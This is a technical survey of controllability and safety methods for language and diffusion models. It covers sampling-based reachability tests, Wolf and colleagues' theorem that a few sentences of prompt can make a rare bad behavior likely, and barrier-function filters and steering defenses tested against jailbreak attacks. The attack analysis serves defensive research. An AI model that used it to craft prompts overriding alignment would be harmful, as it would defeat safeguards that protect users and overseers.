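Success on one task didn't predict success on another. Qwen reached every level of formality but often answered requests about word length with stock sentences such as "A cat sat on a mat". SmolLM3 usually gave an even or odd number as asked, but the result depended on the starting text, so the model wasn't controllable on this task.

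Without examples in the prompt, none of the three models covered the full range of formality in five turns. Feedback often made a model overshoot the target instead of settling on it. Larger Qwen models did better, but even the 14-billion-parameter model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random guessing.

A model that can produce every value of an attribute may still fail to produce the value a user requests. The image generators FLUX-s and SDXL produced every level of color saturation, but the correlation between the requested and actual levels was below 0.1, so a user could get the desired saturation only by trying many prompts. FLUX-s did better when asked for a specific number of objects, with a correlation above 0.9, but its median error was still 3.5 objects on requests for 0 to 20.

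These results depend on the wording of the requests. A model that can't write a sentence with an average word length of 8 on request may still copy one the user supplies. Cheng and colleagues state that the guarantees don't transfer if the distribution of prompts, the set of starting texts or the measurement changes.

### Why random prompts miss the dangerous ones

An ordinary user can use the sampling guarantee to judge whether a kind of request works reliably, but safety depends on whether any prompt at all leads to harm. If one prompt in a billion does, a test with 5,073 random prompts has about a 1 in 200,000 chance of finding a harmful one, and a 95% chance would take about three billion prompts. The guarantee still holds in this case because it doesn't cover outcomes with probability below p.

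An adversary who can see which changes to a prompt bring the model closer to the target can follow them to a prompt that random testing would almost never find. Bhargava and colleagues' results show how large this advantage can be, since their searches reached tokens that the model had ranked near the bottom.

Cheng and colleagues suggest using their method to reject the claim that a range of toxicity scores is reachable. But a sample with no scores in that range supports only the narrower conclusion that the tested prompts rarely produce such scores. The researchers also propose estimating reachable sets under adversarial inputs, which would be more informative, but the guarantee would cover only the attacks included in the input distribution.

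### Making an unlikely behavior likely

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that under certain conditions, some prompt can make a rare bad behavior likely. They write the model's distribution over text as a mixture,

P = a P₋ + (1 − a) P₊,

where P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ a well-behaved one, and a the initial weight of the bad one. By Bayes' rule, a prompt that is more typical of P₋ than of P₊ shifts weight to the bad component. Let β be the average gain per sentence in the logarithm of the odds when the text comes from P₋. Each such sentence then multiplies the odds by about e^β.

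Suppose a is one in a million and β = 5, so each sentence multiplies the odds by about 148. After three sentences the odds are about 3 to 1 in favor of the bad component, and after four they are almost 500 to 1. The theorem gives a sufficient prompt length, in sentences, of

(1/β) [log(1/a) + log(1/ε) + log 4],

where ε is how close the model's average behavior score must come to that of the bad component. With ε = 0.1, this is 3.5 sentences. Making the behavior a thousand times rarer adds only 1.4 sentences, because the length depends on the logarithm of a.

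A system prompt that encourages good behavior increases the required length in proportion to its own length. In a conversation, the model's refusals also work against the user, because they are typical of the good component. Cheng and colleagues avoided such conflicts by choosing starting texts unrelated to the task, so their tests provide little evidence about a system prompt that tells the model to refuse.

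Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B chat, using a version fine-tuned on bad behavior as a stand-in for P₋. The model's behavior changed after a few sentences, roughly as predicted, and the default system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. They also estimated that β was five times larger in the chat model than in the model before safety training. They conjecture that such training may make bad behavior rarer but easier to trigger.

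### What the theorem assumes

A prompt can't always make a bad behavior more likely just because the behavior has positive probability. If each sentence a model writes has a 1% chance of being bad, regardless of the prompt and the earlier sentences, no prompt can make the model worse. The theorem doesn't apply to this model because it has no persistent bad component. A run of n bad sentences has probability 0.01^n, which falls below any fixed positive weight a as n grows.

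The theorem therefore depends on P₋ staying bad after every prompt and remaining distinguishable from P₊ however long the text gets. Wolf and colleagues relax the second condition by allowing the difference to fade slowly. Safety training could still weaken the distinction. If P₊ includes many conversations in which a user writes something hostile and the model refuses, hostile text is no longer strong evidence for P₋, and β falls. The Llama 2 tests suggest that its training hadn't had this effect, but the measured β is only approximate because the fine-tuned stand-in isn't a component of the model.

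Wolf and colleagues also acknowledge that the theorem concerns the next sentence, not a long answer, and assumes that every sentence has a true behavior score. Capping prompt length would block the attack in theory, but a cap of three or four sentences would make most assistants useless.

They conclude that developers need methods that control the model at inference time. The theorem still applies to softer forms of steering. For example, generating n replies and choosing the best-behaved one adds only (log n)/β sentences to the required prompt, or about one sentence for n = 128 and β = 5. The theorem doesn't apply to a hard constraint, because the constraint gives the unwanted output zero probability, but a classifier still has to recognize that output.

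Soatto and colleagues describe a contest between user and designer. The user chooses prompts that bring the model to a toxic state in as few turns as possible. The designer adds a second control input that delays this as long as possible while changing harmless replies very little. Soatto and colleagues don't expect a tractable solution for today's models without further assumptions, such as linear dynamics.

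## Barrier functions for keeping text generation in a safe set

Engineers often use control barrier functions to keep moving systems within hard constraints, which Wolf and colleagues' theorem does not cover. A cruise control built this way keeps the driver's set speed on an open road and slows the car only when it gets too close to the one in front. Researchers have applied these functions to the tokens a model writes, to its activations, and to an idealized transformer in which depth is continuous.

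### The barrier condition

Let h(x) be a safety score that is zero or positive on safe states and negative on unsafe ones. Suppose the state changes at the rate

ẋ = f(x) + g(x) u,

where f is the system's own motion and g determines how the input u acts on it. The score h is a control barrier function if, at every safe state, some permitted input achieves

ḣ ≥ −a h,

where ḣ is the rate of change of the score and a is a positive constant. The score may fall, but the closer it is to zero, the more slowly it must fall, and at zero it can't fall at all. More general versions replace a·h with another increasing function of h that is zero at h = 0.

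A controller that always picks such an input makes the safe set forward invariant. The derivative of e^(at) h is e^(at)(ḣ + a h), which is never negative, so

h(t) ≥ e^(−at) h(0).

A score that starts at zero or above therefore never becomes negative. If the state starts outside the safe set and the condition also holds there, the violation shrinks exponentially. For a system that moves in steps, the condition is h(k+1) ≥ (1 − a) h(k), with a between 0 and 1.

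The hard part is finding a score that some permitted input can always keep from going negative. Take the earlier example x(k+1) = 2x(k) + u(k), where u must stay between −1 and 1 and x between −5 and 5. The obvious score, 5 − |x|, is not a barrier function, because from x = 4 every permitted input takes the state to 7 or more. The score 1 − |x| is a barrier function, because when |x| is at most 1, a permitted input can always cancel the growth. A toxicity classifier is like 5 − |x| because it rates the current text, and its training doesn't ensure that an acceptable continuation exists.

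### The smallest sufficient correction

A safety filter takes the input that the system would have received anyway, the nominal input u_nom, and changes it only as much as the barrier condition requires. By the chain rule, ḣ = ∇h·f + G u, where G = ∇h·g is the immediate effect of the input on the score. The filter minimizes |u − u_nom|² subject to ∇h·f + G u ≥ −a h, and the solution is

u* = u_nom + max(0, −a h − ∇h·f − G u_nom) Gᵀ / |G|².

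This is the same kind of projection that LiSeCo uses, applied to the input instead of to activations. Suppose a robot is 2 meters from a wall, its planned velocity is 3 m/s towards the wall and 1 m/s sideways, and a = 1. The condition limits the approach speed to 2 m/s, so the filter changes the velocity from (3, 1) to (2, 1). At 4 meters, the limit would be 4 m/s and the filter would leave the planned velocity unchanged.

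The formula fails if G is zero, because the input then has no immediate effect on the score. It also assumes that inputs can be as large as necessary.

### Filtering tokens

Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), in *CBF-LLM*, put a barrier filter between a language model's token probabilities and the draw of the next token. A classifier scores the text so far, and the filter keeps a token only if

h(text with the token) ≥ (1 − a) h(text).

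If the current score h is 0.4 and a = 0.5, the next score must be at least 0.2. The rule rejects a token that would lower the score to 0.1, even though the text would still count as safe. If a token lowers the score to 0.2, the next minimum is 0.1. At a = 1 the rule becomes an ordinary blocklist, which rejects only tokens that make the text unsafe, while at a = 0 it rejects any token that lowers the score.

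The filter sets the probability of every failing token to zero and rescales the rest. Miyaoka and Inoue (2025), in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, prove that no other distribution over the passing tokens has a smaller KL divergence from the model's own. The divergence is −log S, where S is the total probability of the passing tokens, so it is about 0.22 if S is 80%. Controlled decoding with exact values also conditions the model on safety, but it weights each token by the chance that the text ends up safe. The barrier filter looks only one token ahead and relies on a classifier trained on whole texts, which Miyaoka and Inoue note may misjudge a fragment like "It is a".

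Both papers steer Llama 3 8B towards positive text. The score is a sentiment classifier's probability for "positive" minus the larger of its probabilities for "negative" and "neutral". The 2024 experiment generated 100 continuations of "Everyone says you will be a good researcher in the future, but". The blocklist rejected 210 tokens per continuation on average, compared with 138 at a = 0.8 and 162 at a = 0.3. The stricter rules rejected fewer tokens, probably because they kept the text away from the boundary, where many continuations fail.

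Miyaoka and Inoue describe all the filtered texts as positive, but one of their blocklist examples contains the phrase "your work is too tiny", addressed to the researcher. The filter kept the score positive even though that sentence is negative.

The 2025 experiment used the first five tokens of 50 Reddit posts. Miyaoka and Inoue chose openings that scored as positive but that the unfiltered model continued in a non-positive way. GPT-5 mini rated the results from 0 to 1.

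| Rate a | Rejected tokens per text | Naturalness | Positiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 0.375 | 0.242 |
| 1 (blocklist) | 368 | 0.358 | 0.368 |
| 0.8 | 299 | 0.333 | 0.356 |
| 0.6 | 469 | 0.364 | 0.363 |
| 0.4 | 335 | 0.347 | 0.350 |
| 0.2 | 575 | 0.327 | 0.385 |
| 0 | 10,500 | 0.324 | 0.660 |

Filtering clearly made the text more positive, but the barrier added little to what a blocklist achieved. Between a = 0.2 and a = 1, the ratings varied without a trend, and the reduction in rejected tokens seen in 2024 appeared at only two of the four intermediate rates. At a = 0, the text was much more positive but could end in a string of cheerful hashtags, including "#lovely #fun #easter".

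### When no token qualifies

The safety theorem assumes that at least one token always passes. The algorithm checks tokens from most to least probable until it finds 30 that pass, but it does not specify what to do if there are fewer. At a = 0, it rejected about 350 tokens for every one it wrote. If a text already has the highest score that any continuation can reach, a = 0 may leave no passing token.

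Requiring 30 tokens is unnecessary. The software could draw a token from the model, test it and draw again if the token fails. This produces exactly the filtered distribution and takes 1/S draws on average, where S is the total probability of the tokens that pass. If S is zero, the software needs a fallback, such as erasing recent tokens or switching to a fixed ending known to be safe.

Miyaoka and Inoue also mention relaxing the rule so that each token satisfies it only with a chosen probability. The guarantee then weakens quickly as the text gets longer. At 99% per token, the chance of at least one failure in a 30-token text can be as high as 26%.

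A filter that tests every token also blocks texts that start badly and end well. The 2025 paper gives the example "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!" and addresses the problem with a version that tests several tokens at a time. This version draws three-token continuations until K of them pass, then picks one. With K = 2, none of its texts were non-positive, compared with 30% for Mudgal and colleagues' blockwise search, which keeps the best of K continuations. At K = 5, the difference disappeared.

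The comparison favors the filter because it can draw as many continuations as it needs, while the blockwise search can draw only K. The filter's texts also had a naturalness of about 0.72, nearly twice that of the unfiltered model in the first experiment. This may be partly because the algorithm draws continuations from the model and then picks among them in proportion to their probability, which counts the probability twice and favors common phrases.

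### Learned barriers on activations

*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies the filter inside the network. Its method, BarrierSteer, treats the activation at layer 20 as the state and each token as a time step. For each model, the method trains four small neural networks to score activations, and an activation counts as safe if all four scores are at least zero. The training data come from replies to attacks based on 320 harmful requests. An automatic classifier labels each reply, and every token in an unsafe reply gets the label "unsafe", including harmless words such as "the". This yields about 2.75 million labeled activations per model.

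BarrierSteer assumes that the controller can directly set the change in activations from one token to the next, instead of modeling how they change. This means that f = 0 and the input is the change itself. The nominal input is the change the language model made on its own. If the current activation scores below zero, the filter applies the smallest correction that satisfies the barrier condition.

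For a flat boundary, with the score in units of distance, the formula gives a simple result. If the previous token scored s(t−1) and the current one scores s(t) < 0, the corrected score is

the larger of s(t) and s(t−1) + a|s(t)|.

With a = 0.01, a previous score of 0.5 and a current score of −1, the corrected score is 0.51, which essentially undoes the last step. If the previous score was −0.5, the corrected score is −0.49, so an activation that is already unsafe returns to the safe set very slowly.

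Their theorem that the safe set is *locally* forward invariant is weaker than it sounds, because the filter acts only after an activation has crossed the boundary. The theorem also assumes that the next step starts from the edited activation, but an edit at layer 20 affects only later layers. As with Eshraghi and colleagues' token gates, such an edit changes the next token's activation at that layer only by changing which word the model writes. Tran and colleagues say that the guarantee covers only activations and holds only if the learned barriers are accurate.

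The tests used nine attack methods, some automatic and some written by people, to try to make the models comply with 80 harmful requests. The training data included all nine methods but none of these requests. A tenth, adaptive attack, which was not used to train the barriers, optimizes its prompts against the defended model. SaP, the polytope method from *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, uses flat boundaries.

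| Model | Nine attacks: unsteered | SaP | BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack: unsteered | BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 70% | 53.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 23.9% | 0.8% | 74% | 19.6% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% | 6.9% | 1.3% | 72% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 5.4% | 0.7% | 62% | 24.8% |

BarrierSteer stopped almost all attacks of the nine familiar kinds. Against the adaptive attack, it worked very well on Llama2 but poorly on Gemma, where results varied widely between runs (standard deviation of 23 points). The same classifier labeled the training data and judged the results, so the success rates don't account for its errors.

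Side effects were mostly small. Models refused harmless questions that resemble harmful ones more often, but by at most four points, and MMLU scores changed by less than two. However, Qwen2's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 24.9% to 13.0%, though Tran and colleagues describe utility as preserved. Three other steering methods scored 12% to 13% on the same test, so the drop may come from the shared software rather than the barrier.

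A larger rate *a* forces a stronger correction. On Qwen2, raising *a* from 0.01 to 1 cut the adaptive attack's success rate from 24.8% to 2.7%. It also raised refusals of harmless questions from 29% to 77% and lowered the MMLU score from 55.7 to 37.8.

### Combining barriers

With a separate barrier for each kind of harm, the text is safe when the smallest of the scores b₁, …, b_K is at least zero, but the minimum has no gradient where two scores are equal. Tran and colleagues use a smooth substitute,

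B = −(1/κ) log Σ exp(−κ b_k).

B is never larger than the smallest score, so B ≥ 0 ensures that every constraint holds. The gap between B and the smallest score is at most (log K)/κ, or 0.026 for K = 14 barriers and κ = 100. Because only one constraint remains, the closed-form filter applies, and the correction takes 2.4 milliseconds per steered token, compared with 191 milliseconds for SaP.

The experiments on Qwen2 used one trained barrier for each of 14 kinds of harm. The unsteered model gave harmful replies to 22.8% of prompts. A single barrier reduced this to 4.7% on average, even though the test covered all 14 kinds, and combining the barriers reduced it to 0.9%. The combined rate was 2.9% with flat boundaries instead of neural networks, so most of the reduction doesn't depend on curved boundaries.

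### ODESteer

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ODESteer*, use barriers to find a steering direction. Their score is the log-density ratio

h(x) = log [ p₊(x) / p₋(x) ],

where p₊ and p₋ are the densities of desirable and undesirable activations. Steering follows the gradient, ẋ = ∇h(x), for a chosen time T. If both densities are Gaussian with the same unit variance in every direction, the gradient is the difference between their means. Activation Addition then amounts to covering the whole time T in one step. A linear probe also gives a constant gradient, namely its weights. Zhao and colleagues interpret RE-CONTROL in the same way, with the predicted reward minus a threshold as the barrier.

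A curved score can help steer activations when the desirable and undesirable ones have the same mean. Suppose both are Gaussian with mean 0, but the desirable activations have variance 1 and the undesirable ones have variance 4. The difference-in-means steering vector is then zero. The log ratio of the desirable density to the undesirable one is log 2 − 3x²/8, which is positive for |x| below 1.36, and its gradient, −3x/4, points towards 0. Starting from x = 3, following the gradient in tiny steps for T = 3 leads to 0.32, while a single step of size 3 leads to −3.75, which is farther from 0 than the start.

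Along the gradient, ḣ = |∇h|², which is never negative, so an activation that enters the safe set stays there. Zhao and colleagues add that every activation eventually enters if h increases everywhere. In practice T is finite, and in the example T = 0.5 moves the activation only to 2.06, which is still outside the safe set. With more complicated scores, the activation can also get stuck at a local maximum below zero.

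Time in this theorem measures the progress of an edit within one layer, so it is also different from the three clocks introduced at the start. "Staying in the safe set" means that further editing would not make the activation unsafe. It does not cover later layers or tokens. Because ODESteer also has no nominal input, it pushes activations that are already safe, so it is a barrier-guided steering method rather than a safety filter.

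The method beat the best earlier one-step steering methods by 5.7% on TruthfulQA, 2.5% on the helpfulness dataset UltraFeedback and 2.4% on RealToxicityPrompts. Skifstad and colleagues call both ODESteer and CBF-LLM reactive because they respond to the current score without planning for later layers or tokens. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) extends the density-ratio idea to activations confined to a sphere and adjusts the steering strength for each activation. It reports better results than earlier methods for nearly every combination of model and task.

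### Controlling only the first token

Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada (2025), in *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, analyze a transformer in which depth is continuous time. Normalization keeps each token's vector on the surface of an ellipsoid, and attention and the feed-forward part move it along that surface. They place one extra token before the prompt. The controller moves this token's vector as it likes, and all other tokens follow the network's equations. The safety score is

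h = L − c(y),

where y is the last token's vector, c a smooth toxicity classifier and L the highest acceptable toxicity. They use the last token because the network predicts the next word from it.

The input sets the *velocity* of the first token, and attention makes the last token's velocity depend on the first token's *position*. The input therefore has no immediate effect on ḣ, and G in the filter formula is zero. Control engineers say that h has relative degree two because the input first affects its second derivative. Brakes likewise affect the second derivative of a car's distance from a wall, so the driver has to brake early.

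The remedy is a second score that includes the speed of approach:

h₁ = ḣ + a h, with the condition ḣ₁ ≥ −b h₁.

If h and h₁ both start at or above zero, h₁ stays at or above zero by the argument for ordinary barriers. Then ḣ ≥ −a h, so h stays at or above zero too. For example, with a = b = 1 and a car approaching a wall at 4 m/s, h₁ is 6 at 10 meters, and the car may even speed up a little. At 5 meters, h₁ is 1, and the car must brake at 3 m/s² or more. At 3 meters, h₁ is −1, so the guarantee no longer applies, even though the car hasn't hit the wall.

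An input that satisfies the second condition always exists if the classifier's gradient is nonzero everywhere except possibly well inside the safe set, and if moving the first token can push the last token in any direction along the surface. Silvestre and colleagues prove that, at any given state, the requirement on the first token holds for all attention weights except a set of zero volume. They express the first token's effect as a matrix whose determinant is an analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume, and a single choice of weights where it is nonzero rules out the first case.

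This is a strong result for such a small intervention, but the paper contains no experiments and leaves the design of the controller open. The guarantee covers only one pass through the layers. After the model writes a word, a new pass begins on the longer text, and both scores must again start at zero or above. The filter also keeps the last token safe at every depth, although only its position after the last layer determines the next word.

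### What "almost every" means for one model

Silvestre and colleagues conclude that h is a barrier function for almost every choice of weights. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* that this result holds only at each state separately, and that the exceptional weights can differ from state to state. The result therefore doesn't guarantee that a developer's single set of weights has the property at every state that generation may visit.

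To see the difference, suppose two tokens move on a circle, at angles θ₁ and θ₂, and attention weighs them equally and rotates their vectors by a fixed angle φ. Moving the first token then pushes the last one along the circle with a strength proportional to cos(θ₁ + φ − θ₂). In any given state, only two values of φ make this zero, so the controller has influence in that state for almost every model. But every model of this kind also has states in which the controller has no influence, because the strength is zero whenever the last token is at a right angle to the rotated first token.

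Singh and colleagues say that the developer must check a given model over the whole region where the guarantee should apply. They propose checking that the determinant from the earlier proof isn't zero, but this is not sufficient. In the example, the determinant is positive at every state, including those where the controller has no effect. The determinant leaves out the normalization, which cancels any push that points away from the circle. A sound check has to measure the controller's effect along the surface. With that change, the result for almost every choice of weights at each state still holds.

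### A margin from the boundary

An ordinary barrier lets the score come arbitrarily close to zero, where the smallest error makes the text unsafe. Singh and colleagues' filter keeps h above a clearance margin ε and restores it to a higher target level h_c. It uses a barrier Lyapunov function, a penalty that becomes infinite at the margin:

V(h) = log[ h / (h − ε) ].

The filter requires V to fall towards its value at the target,

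V̇ ≤ −β [V(h) − V(h_c)],

which sets a minimum for ḣ at each score. With their settings ε = 0.1, h_c = 0.3 and β = 2, the score must rise by at least 0.115 per unit of time at h = 0.2, and at h = 0.4 it may fall by up to 0.28. They apply this requirement through h₁, because the input still acts only on the second derivative. The result is a floor,

h(t) ≥ the smaller of h(0) and h_c,

for as long as the state stays in the region where the two requirements hold. A prompt that starts below the target must already be improving fast enough, or the guarantee doesn't cover it.

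An ordinary barrier can provide the same floor. Replacing h with h − h_c in the first condition gives ḣ ≥ −a(h − h_c), which keeps a score above h_c if it starts there and otherwise raises it towards h_c. Engineers would make this change by setting a stricter toxicity limit.

The filter also tolerates limited disturbances. Suppose an error of size at most δ enters through the first token, and an error of size 1 there can change ḣ₁ by at most M. With the settings above, some floor above ε remains as long as Mδ is at most about 0.117, the largest rise the filter ever requires. At Mδ = 0.05, the floor drops from 0.30 to 0.27. A developer who knows M and δ can add Mδ to the filter's requirement and keep the full floor. The theorem doesn't cover errors that act directly on the last token, such as a mistake in the model of attention.

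The simulation used a transformer with one attention head and two tokens on a circle. It used adversarial disturbances to compare the filter with an ordinary barrier set at the toxicity limit itself.

| | Ordinary barrier | Barrier Lyapunov filter |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the lowest score in each run | 0.080 | 0.340 |
| Runs that crossed the limit, no disturbance | 0% | 0% |
| Runs that crossed the limit, δ = 0.1 | 55% | 18% |
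| Runs that crossed the limit, δ = 0.2 | 78% | 65% |
| Average control effort (root mean square) | 0.43 | 24.2 |

The new filter kept a greater distance and withstood the smaller disturbance better, but a fairer comparison would have given the ordinary barrier a stricter limit too. Even without disturbance, two of the 150 runs (1.3%) fell below the margin of 0.1. The theorem assumes that the controller updates continuously, but the simulation updates it at intervals.

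The control effort was 56 times as large. The filter divides by the input's effect on h₁, which is zero at the powerless states described above and at the safest point, where the classifier's gradient is zero. Corrections near these states can be very large, and the theorem doesn't limit their size.

The mathematical model leaves out discrete layers, causal masking (which hides later tokens from earlier ones) and random token sampling. Singh and colleagues state that "nothing is claimed for deployed language models".

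### How classifier error uses up the margin

The filter needs a smooth classifier, because it uses second derivatives. Many classifiers aren't smooth, so a developer would train a smooth copy. Suppose the copy's toxicity score differs from the original's by at most η at every state. If the filter keeps the copy's score at least ε below the limit, then

original margin ≥ copy's margin − η ≥ ε − η.

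With ε = 0.1 and η = 0.04, the original classifier has a margin of 0.06. If η rises to 0.15, the bound is −0.05, so the text may exceed the limit by up to 0.05. An ordinary barrier has ε = 0, so any error can make the text unsafe.

The same subtraction applies to the gap between a classifier and human judgment, which is likely to be much larger, but nobody has a value of η for that gap. Because η is the largest error at any state the filter allows, a classifier that is off by 0.02 on average may still have an η of at least 0.5 if it is off by that much on one unusual sentence. The worst error found in testing is only a lower bound on η, since untested states may have larger errors.

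## Barrier functions for diffusion and flow models

Classifier error is no concern when the safe set has an exact formula, as it often does for robot movements. A diffusion planner generates a whole path at once as a list of positions, much as an image model generates a grid of pixels. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDiffuser*, keep such paths away from an elliptical obstacle by requiring, at every point (x, y),

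((x − x₀)/a)² + ((y − y₀)/b)² ≥ 1,

where (x₀, y₀) is the obstacle's center and a and b are its half-widths. For a robot walking under a low roof, they require z + φv ≤ H, where z is the height of its head, v its upward speed, H the height of the roof and φ a positive constant. The faster the head rises, the more clearance it needs.

Barrier functions also suit diffusion models because the sample is continuous. A controller can adjust it by any amount, while a token filter can only accept or reject tokens. Because the adjustment acts directly on the sample, it can change the safety score immediately wherever the score's gradient isn't zero. The same is true of flow-matching models, which learn a velocity field that carries noise to data and usually add no fresh noise during sampling.

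### Starting outside the safe set

Generation starts from random noise, which almost always violates the constraint, but the sample must be safe when denoising ends. With a fixed safe set, a barrier condition only makes the violation shrink exponentially. If it shrinks by 2% per step, 0.6% of it remains after 256 steps.

For SafeDiffuser's first variant, Xiao and colleagues argue that near the boundary, random noise has some chance p of carrying the path into the safe set at each step, so the chance of staying outside for j steps is (1 − p)^j. They conclude that the final path is safe with "almost probability 1". This is weaker than a guarantee because p is unknown. Their third variant avoids the problem by starting with a looser constraint and tightening it during denoising.

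Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026), in *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions*, develop this idea for diffusion and flow models in general. Their constricting barrier function is

B(x, t) = h(x) + ε(t),

where h is the ordinary safety score. The allowance ε starts at least as large as the initial violation and falls to zero by the end. The states with B ≥ 0 form a tube that contains the starting noise and narrows to the safe set. Each denoising step of length δ has three parts:

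1. The network proposes a move, and the software draws the noise for this step.
2. The software estimates what B would be after the move.
3. If necessary, it adds the smallest correction that achieves B(next) ≥ (1 − aδ) B(now), where a is a chosen rate.

Suppose the state is a single number, h(x) = x, and sampling takes ten steps with aδ = 0.1. If the starting noise is x = −4, ε can start at 4 and fall by 0.4 per step. After the first step, x must be at least −3.6. If the model's move, including noise, would lead to −4.3, the software adds 0.7. If it would lead to −3.2, the software makes no correction, and B = x + ε becomes 0.4. After the next step, B must be at least 90% of that value, or 0.36, so x must be at least −2.84. After the tenth step, ε is zero, so x must be at least 0.

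The safety theorem has a short proof. B starts at zero or above, and no step can make it negative if aδ is at most 1 and the condition in part 3 holds exactly at every step. At the end B equals h, so the sample is safe. This holds for any noise sequence, any shape of safe set and any network.

Sometimes no correction can meet that condition, even when the sample is already safe. Let h(x) = 1 − x², let ε fall from 8 in steps of 0.8, and let aδ = 0.05. If the sample reaches x = 0 after one step, B is 8.2 and must be at least 7.79 at the next step. But h never exceeds 1, so B can be at most 7.4 at that step. *Capability Composition in Heterogeneous Teams via Barrier-Guided Diffusion Sampling* (Morales, Egerstedt and colleagues, 2026) fixes this by never requiring h itself to exceed 0.15, and the theorem still holds.

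### Why the controller must see the noise

Control engineers had earlier looked for a guarantee that doesn't require seeing the noise. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) contains a theorem that the state stays safe forever with probability one if, whenever h is positive,

(average rate of change of h) ≥ −h.

*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) shows that this theorem is false. Clark also wrote the original paper. The counterexample is Brownian motion (pure noise without drift) with h(x) = x. The average rate of change is zero, so the condition holds, but 32% of paths starting at x = 1 go below zero by time 1, and 62% do by time 4.

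The condition fails because over a short time δ, drift moves the state by an amount proportional to δ, while noise moves it by an amount proportional to √δ. With δ = 0.0001, a drift of 1 contributes 0.0001 and noise of unit strength contributes about 0.01. Close enough to the boundary, noise outweighs any bounded drift. The original proof proceeds from one crossing of a chosen level to the next, but once Brownian motion reaches a level, it crosses it infinitely often in any interval starting then, however short. The crossing times therefore all coincide, and the proof cannot cover any later time.

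So and colleagues derive a condition that does work. If m is the average rate of change of h and s the strength of the noise in h, it requires

m ≥ s²/h − h² α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The term s²/h grows without limit near the boundary, so the control must too, as *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* (2021) also notes. Even unbounded control can fail if it grows too slowly. With s = 1, a drift of 1/√h leaves a positive chance of reaching the boundary, while a drift of 1/h never reaches it. Nishimura and Hoshino (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability*, also offer a weaker alternative, a barrier function for evaluating the probability of staying safe.

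These results assume continuous time, but a sampler moves in finite steps. Suppose h = 0.05, the noise scale is s = 1 and the step size is δ = 0.01. A drift of 1/h raises the mean of h to 0.25 after one step, but the noise in that step has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the state still leaves the safe set 0.6% of the time. A controller that acts before the Gaussian noise is drawn cannot reduce this probability to zero.

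A sampler generates its own noise, so a controller can use the noise's actual value when choosing a correction. Gadginmath and colleagues' controller does this, so it doesn't need to rely on averages. SafeDiffuser also corrects each step after the noise has been added. Deterministic samplers add no noise after the start, so their controllers don't have to account for it.

### Errors from finite steps

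The theorem requires the exact condition, but Gadginmath and colleagues enforce a linear approximation of it, which gives the same closed-form correction as the safety filter for text. The approximation ignores the curvature of h. Suppose the safe set is a disk of radius 1 with h = 1 − x² − y², and the state is at the edge, at (1, 0). If noise moves it sideways to (1, 0.3), the linear approximation predicts no change in h, but h actually falls from 0 to −0.09.

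Smaller steps don't solve this when there is noise. With steps a quarter as long, the typical sideways move halves and each step's error falls to a quarter, but there are four times as many steps, so the errors add up to the same total. Later corrections use the true score, but they reduce a deficit only at the rate a. If curvature lowers the score by C per unit of time, B can settle near −C/a however small the steps are. Without noise, each step's error shrinks with δ², so the total error goes to zero as the steps get smaller. Gadginmath and colleagues acknowledge that they have no bound on the accumulated violation.

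Morales and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the earlier paper, point out that the guarantee is lost when a linearized correction violates the exact condition. Their sampler therefore checks the correction against the exact condition. If the correction fails, the sampler recomputes the linear approximation at the point it has reached and tries again, up to 300 times. It also scores an estimate of the finished path instead of the noisy path.

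They tested this in a simulated escape room, where two robots must pass a door that stays open only while one of them is on a pad or in the doorway. About 30% of the generated plans met all constraints, compared with none without the repeated search. In most failures, a robot ended up at the shut door, probably because the search had reached a local maximum of h below zero. In an easier task, in which a boat must carry a vehicle across a river, all plans succeeded. Projecting the sample towards the safe set after every step did slightly better in the escape room (36%), but it changed the samples about 400 times as much, measured by control energy.

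If h has an exact formula, the software can compute it for the finished plan and discard the plan if the score is negative. In the escape room, getting a plan that passes would take 3.3 attempts on average. Every plan that passes is safe, whatever went wrong during denoising. Steering makes this practical, because none of the unsteered plans in these tests met the constraints.

### What the correction does to the samples

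Gadginmath and colleagues also state a bound on how far the safe outputs drift from the original model's:

KL divergence ≤ ½ E[ Σ |u|² δ/σ² ],

where u is the correction and σ the noise strength. This is the same quadratic cost as in classifier guidance. It suggests correcting early, when σ is large and the correction is cheap, and the tube is meant to encourage this.

I don't think the bound is correct, because its proof treats u as if the controller had chosen it before seeing the noise. A one-step, one-dimensional sampler that moves every sample below zero to exactly zero is a counterexample. It puts a positive share of its outputs at a single point, which has probability zero under the original model, so the KL divergence is infinite while the right-hand side of the bound is finite. The bound fails because the controller sees the noise first, which is also why the safety theorem works.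 The sum of |u|² still measures the size of the controller's corrections, so correcting early may be sensible, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

In one experiment, a bedroom image generator had to reproduce a picture of a window in a patch of 50 by 70 pixels, with a squared color error of at most 0.005 per pixel. Gadginmath and colleagues report that every image met the constraint. The largest linearization error in a single step was between 5.8 and 22.7, depending on how ε decreased, so the theorem doesn't guarantee this result. The approximation is also unnecessary here, since the allowed colors for each pixel form a ball and the nearest point in a ball has a simple formula.

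They compared the area outside the patch in 500 steered and 500 unsteered images. The Vendi score, which measures diversity, fell from 7.35 to about 6.6, and the FID was about 47. They conclude that quality was preserved, but they don't give the FID between two sets of unsteered images, so we can't tell how much of the 47 is due to the small samples. The kernel inception distance, a related measure that corrects for sample size, was about 0.010, and it would average zero for two sets from the same distribution. This suggests a real but modest change.

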